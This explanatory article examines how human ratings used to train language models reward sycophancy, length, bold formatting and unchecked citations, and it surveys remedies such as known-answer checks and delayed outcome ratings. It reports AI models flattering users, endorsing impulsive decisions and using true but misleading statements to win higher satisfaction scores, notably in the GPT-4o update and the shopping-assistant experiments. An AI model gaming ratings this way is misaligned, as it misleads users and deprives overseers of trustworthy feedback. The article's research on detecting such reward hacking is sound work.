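*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a shopping task, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

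### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public when OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had judged this unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

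OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

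The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. The earlier account included a plan to base training more heavily on long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI wrote both accounts, and neither gives figures for the tests or the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unknown how much of the problem the new reward caused. Feedback from many users may still have helped reveal what the small trial had missed, since OpenAI was monitoring it during the two days in which the problem became clear.

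Later experiments help explain the favourable trial. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated themselves 13% more likely to reuse a sycophantic model.

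### Length and formatting

Raters can also respond to how an answer looks. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous models. They estimated the effects of several features at once, controlling for which models wrote the answers. When an answer exceeded its rival by one standard deviation on a feature, its odds of winning were higher by 11.0% for bold text, 8.3% for length and 16.8% for varied vocabulary.

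An 11.0% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%. That effect is small, but training can push a style much further than one standard deviation. If each further standard deviation had the same effect, a difference of three in bold text would give a 58% chance. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

These are associations, and a longer or better organised answer may really be better. Adjusting for style did not bring the ranking closer to an independent measure of ability, as we would expect if style were pure bias. For 38 models, Spearman's rho with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of benchmark performance, was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.64 for the fully adjusted one. The difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to trust the adjusted ranking more.

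Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. They also recommend running experiments that vary the formatting of identical content. A developer checking for drift could easily do the same by removing bold text and headings before people rate the outputs. Length is harder to equalise, because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

### Experts, more time and better tools

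Experts cost more than ordinary raters and can have similar biases. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6 had written answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and the answers meant to be better were nearly always longer. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers compared the original "excellent" answers with new, longer versions of the weaker ones. Preference for the "excellent" answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

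Yang and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple model. If Q is the advantage from everything except length, and reversing the lengths only reverses the length effect L, then

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original preference. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share that length doesn't explain. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since the longer versions could contain more useful analysis. The project took 242 hours of lawyers' time, worth about $48,500, or $16 for each of its 3,069 evaluations.

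More time should help when the evidence is available and raters can recognise it. A passage of 5,000 tokens has perhaps 3,750 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, or about five times the evaluators' three-minute limit. But the programming evaluators already had time to run tests, and Wen and colleagues did not measure whether a longer limit would have helped either group.

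Tools for checking facts can also fail, because raters may not use them or may use them in ways a model can predict. The programming evaluators could run the code, but wrong programs often passed their simple tests. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people compared models that search the web, irrelevant citations raised an answer's chance of winning almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). The citations seem to have made answers look reliable to people who didn't check the links.

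The result was better on *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature. Its users preferred citations that matched the claims, and length influenced them less than half as much as it influenced Search Arena's users. The two platforms also had different questions, so the users' expertise may not explain the difference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. But raters can see such a mismatch on the page, while they have to open the source to find an unsupported claim. Developers could pay someone to check each source as a separate task, though this would take much more work per answer.

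### Separate ratings, known answers and later outcomes

Asking raters to score each quality separately can stop one quality from hiding another. In the translation experiments, raters who marked each type of error showed that some of the sentences selected by the metric were more fluent but less accurate. Separate ratings are less useful if the list of criteria omits an important quality, or if a rater's overall impression influences every rating (the halo effect).

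Yang and colleagues also had lawyers score answers against expert-written rubrics. The resulting rankings had an average Spearman's rho of 0.15 with the intended order of quality, compared with 0.91 when lawyers chose between two answers. Scoring with rubrics also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation against 1.9. But always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons, so length may explain much of the 0.91 correlation. Rubrics are still useful for finding out what is wrong with an answer.

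The clearest way to find out whether raters are being misled is to use tasks with known answers. A developer can mix these into the regular sample and record how often raters accept a wrong output. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increases that Wen and colleagues found, each checkpoint would need about 65 wrong answers to the reading questions or 110 wrong programs. At ten minutes per program, evaluating 110 programs takes about 18 hours. Adding an equal number of correct programs, so that raters can't just reject everything, raises the total to about 37 hours.

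This check covers only tasks that have a verifiable answer. A model could stay honest about programs while becoming more flattering about users' personal decisions, as the good offline results for GPT-4o suggest. The check also doesn't provide a ready-made detector for other outputs. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier on internal activations to find wrong programs. The method did little better than chance on their own model, although it worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

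To evaluate advice, developers can wait and ask people how things turned out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and separate data from its feedback buttons. Users rated conversations more favourably than average when those conversations risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, which an immediate rating could not have captured.

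In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of delaying the rating until after the outcome. They trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while a simulated customer could learn about those features only by asking the assistant. The result was −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable product, 0 if they bought nothing, and the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid if they bought a suitable one. Paying $500 when a suitable product cost $400 therefore counted as 0.8. When the simulated customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the average result fell below zero. When the rating came after a simulated outcome, both rose.

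The simulated outcomes can be inaccurate, as long as the errors don't depend on what the assistant said, because the assistant then gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is. People in an online study made better choices, and were more satisfied, with assistants trained this way. But most of the evidence comes from a language model playing the customer, in a setting where the right choice is easy to define.

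Real outcomes take longer to observe and depend on more than the advice. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad. A developer would need many cases to average out these other factors, and by then the training run would probably be over. Tasks with known answers are therefore better for deciding when to stop a run, and delayed outcomes are better for checking whether the ratings used in the next run are reliable.
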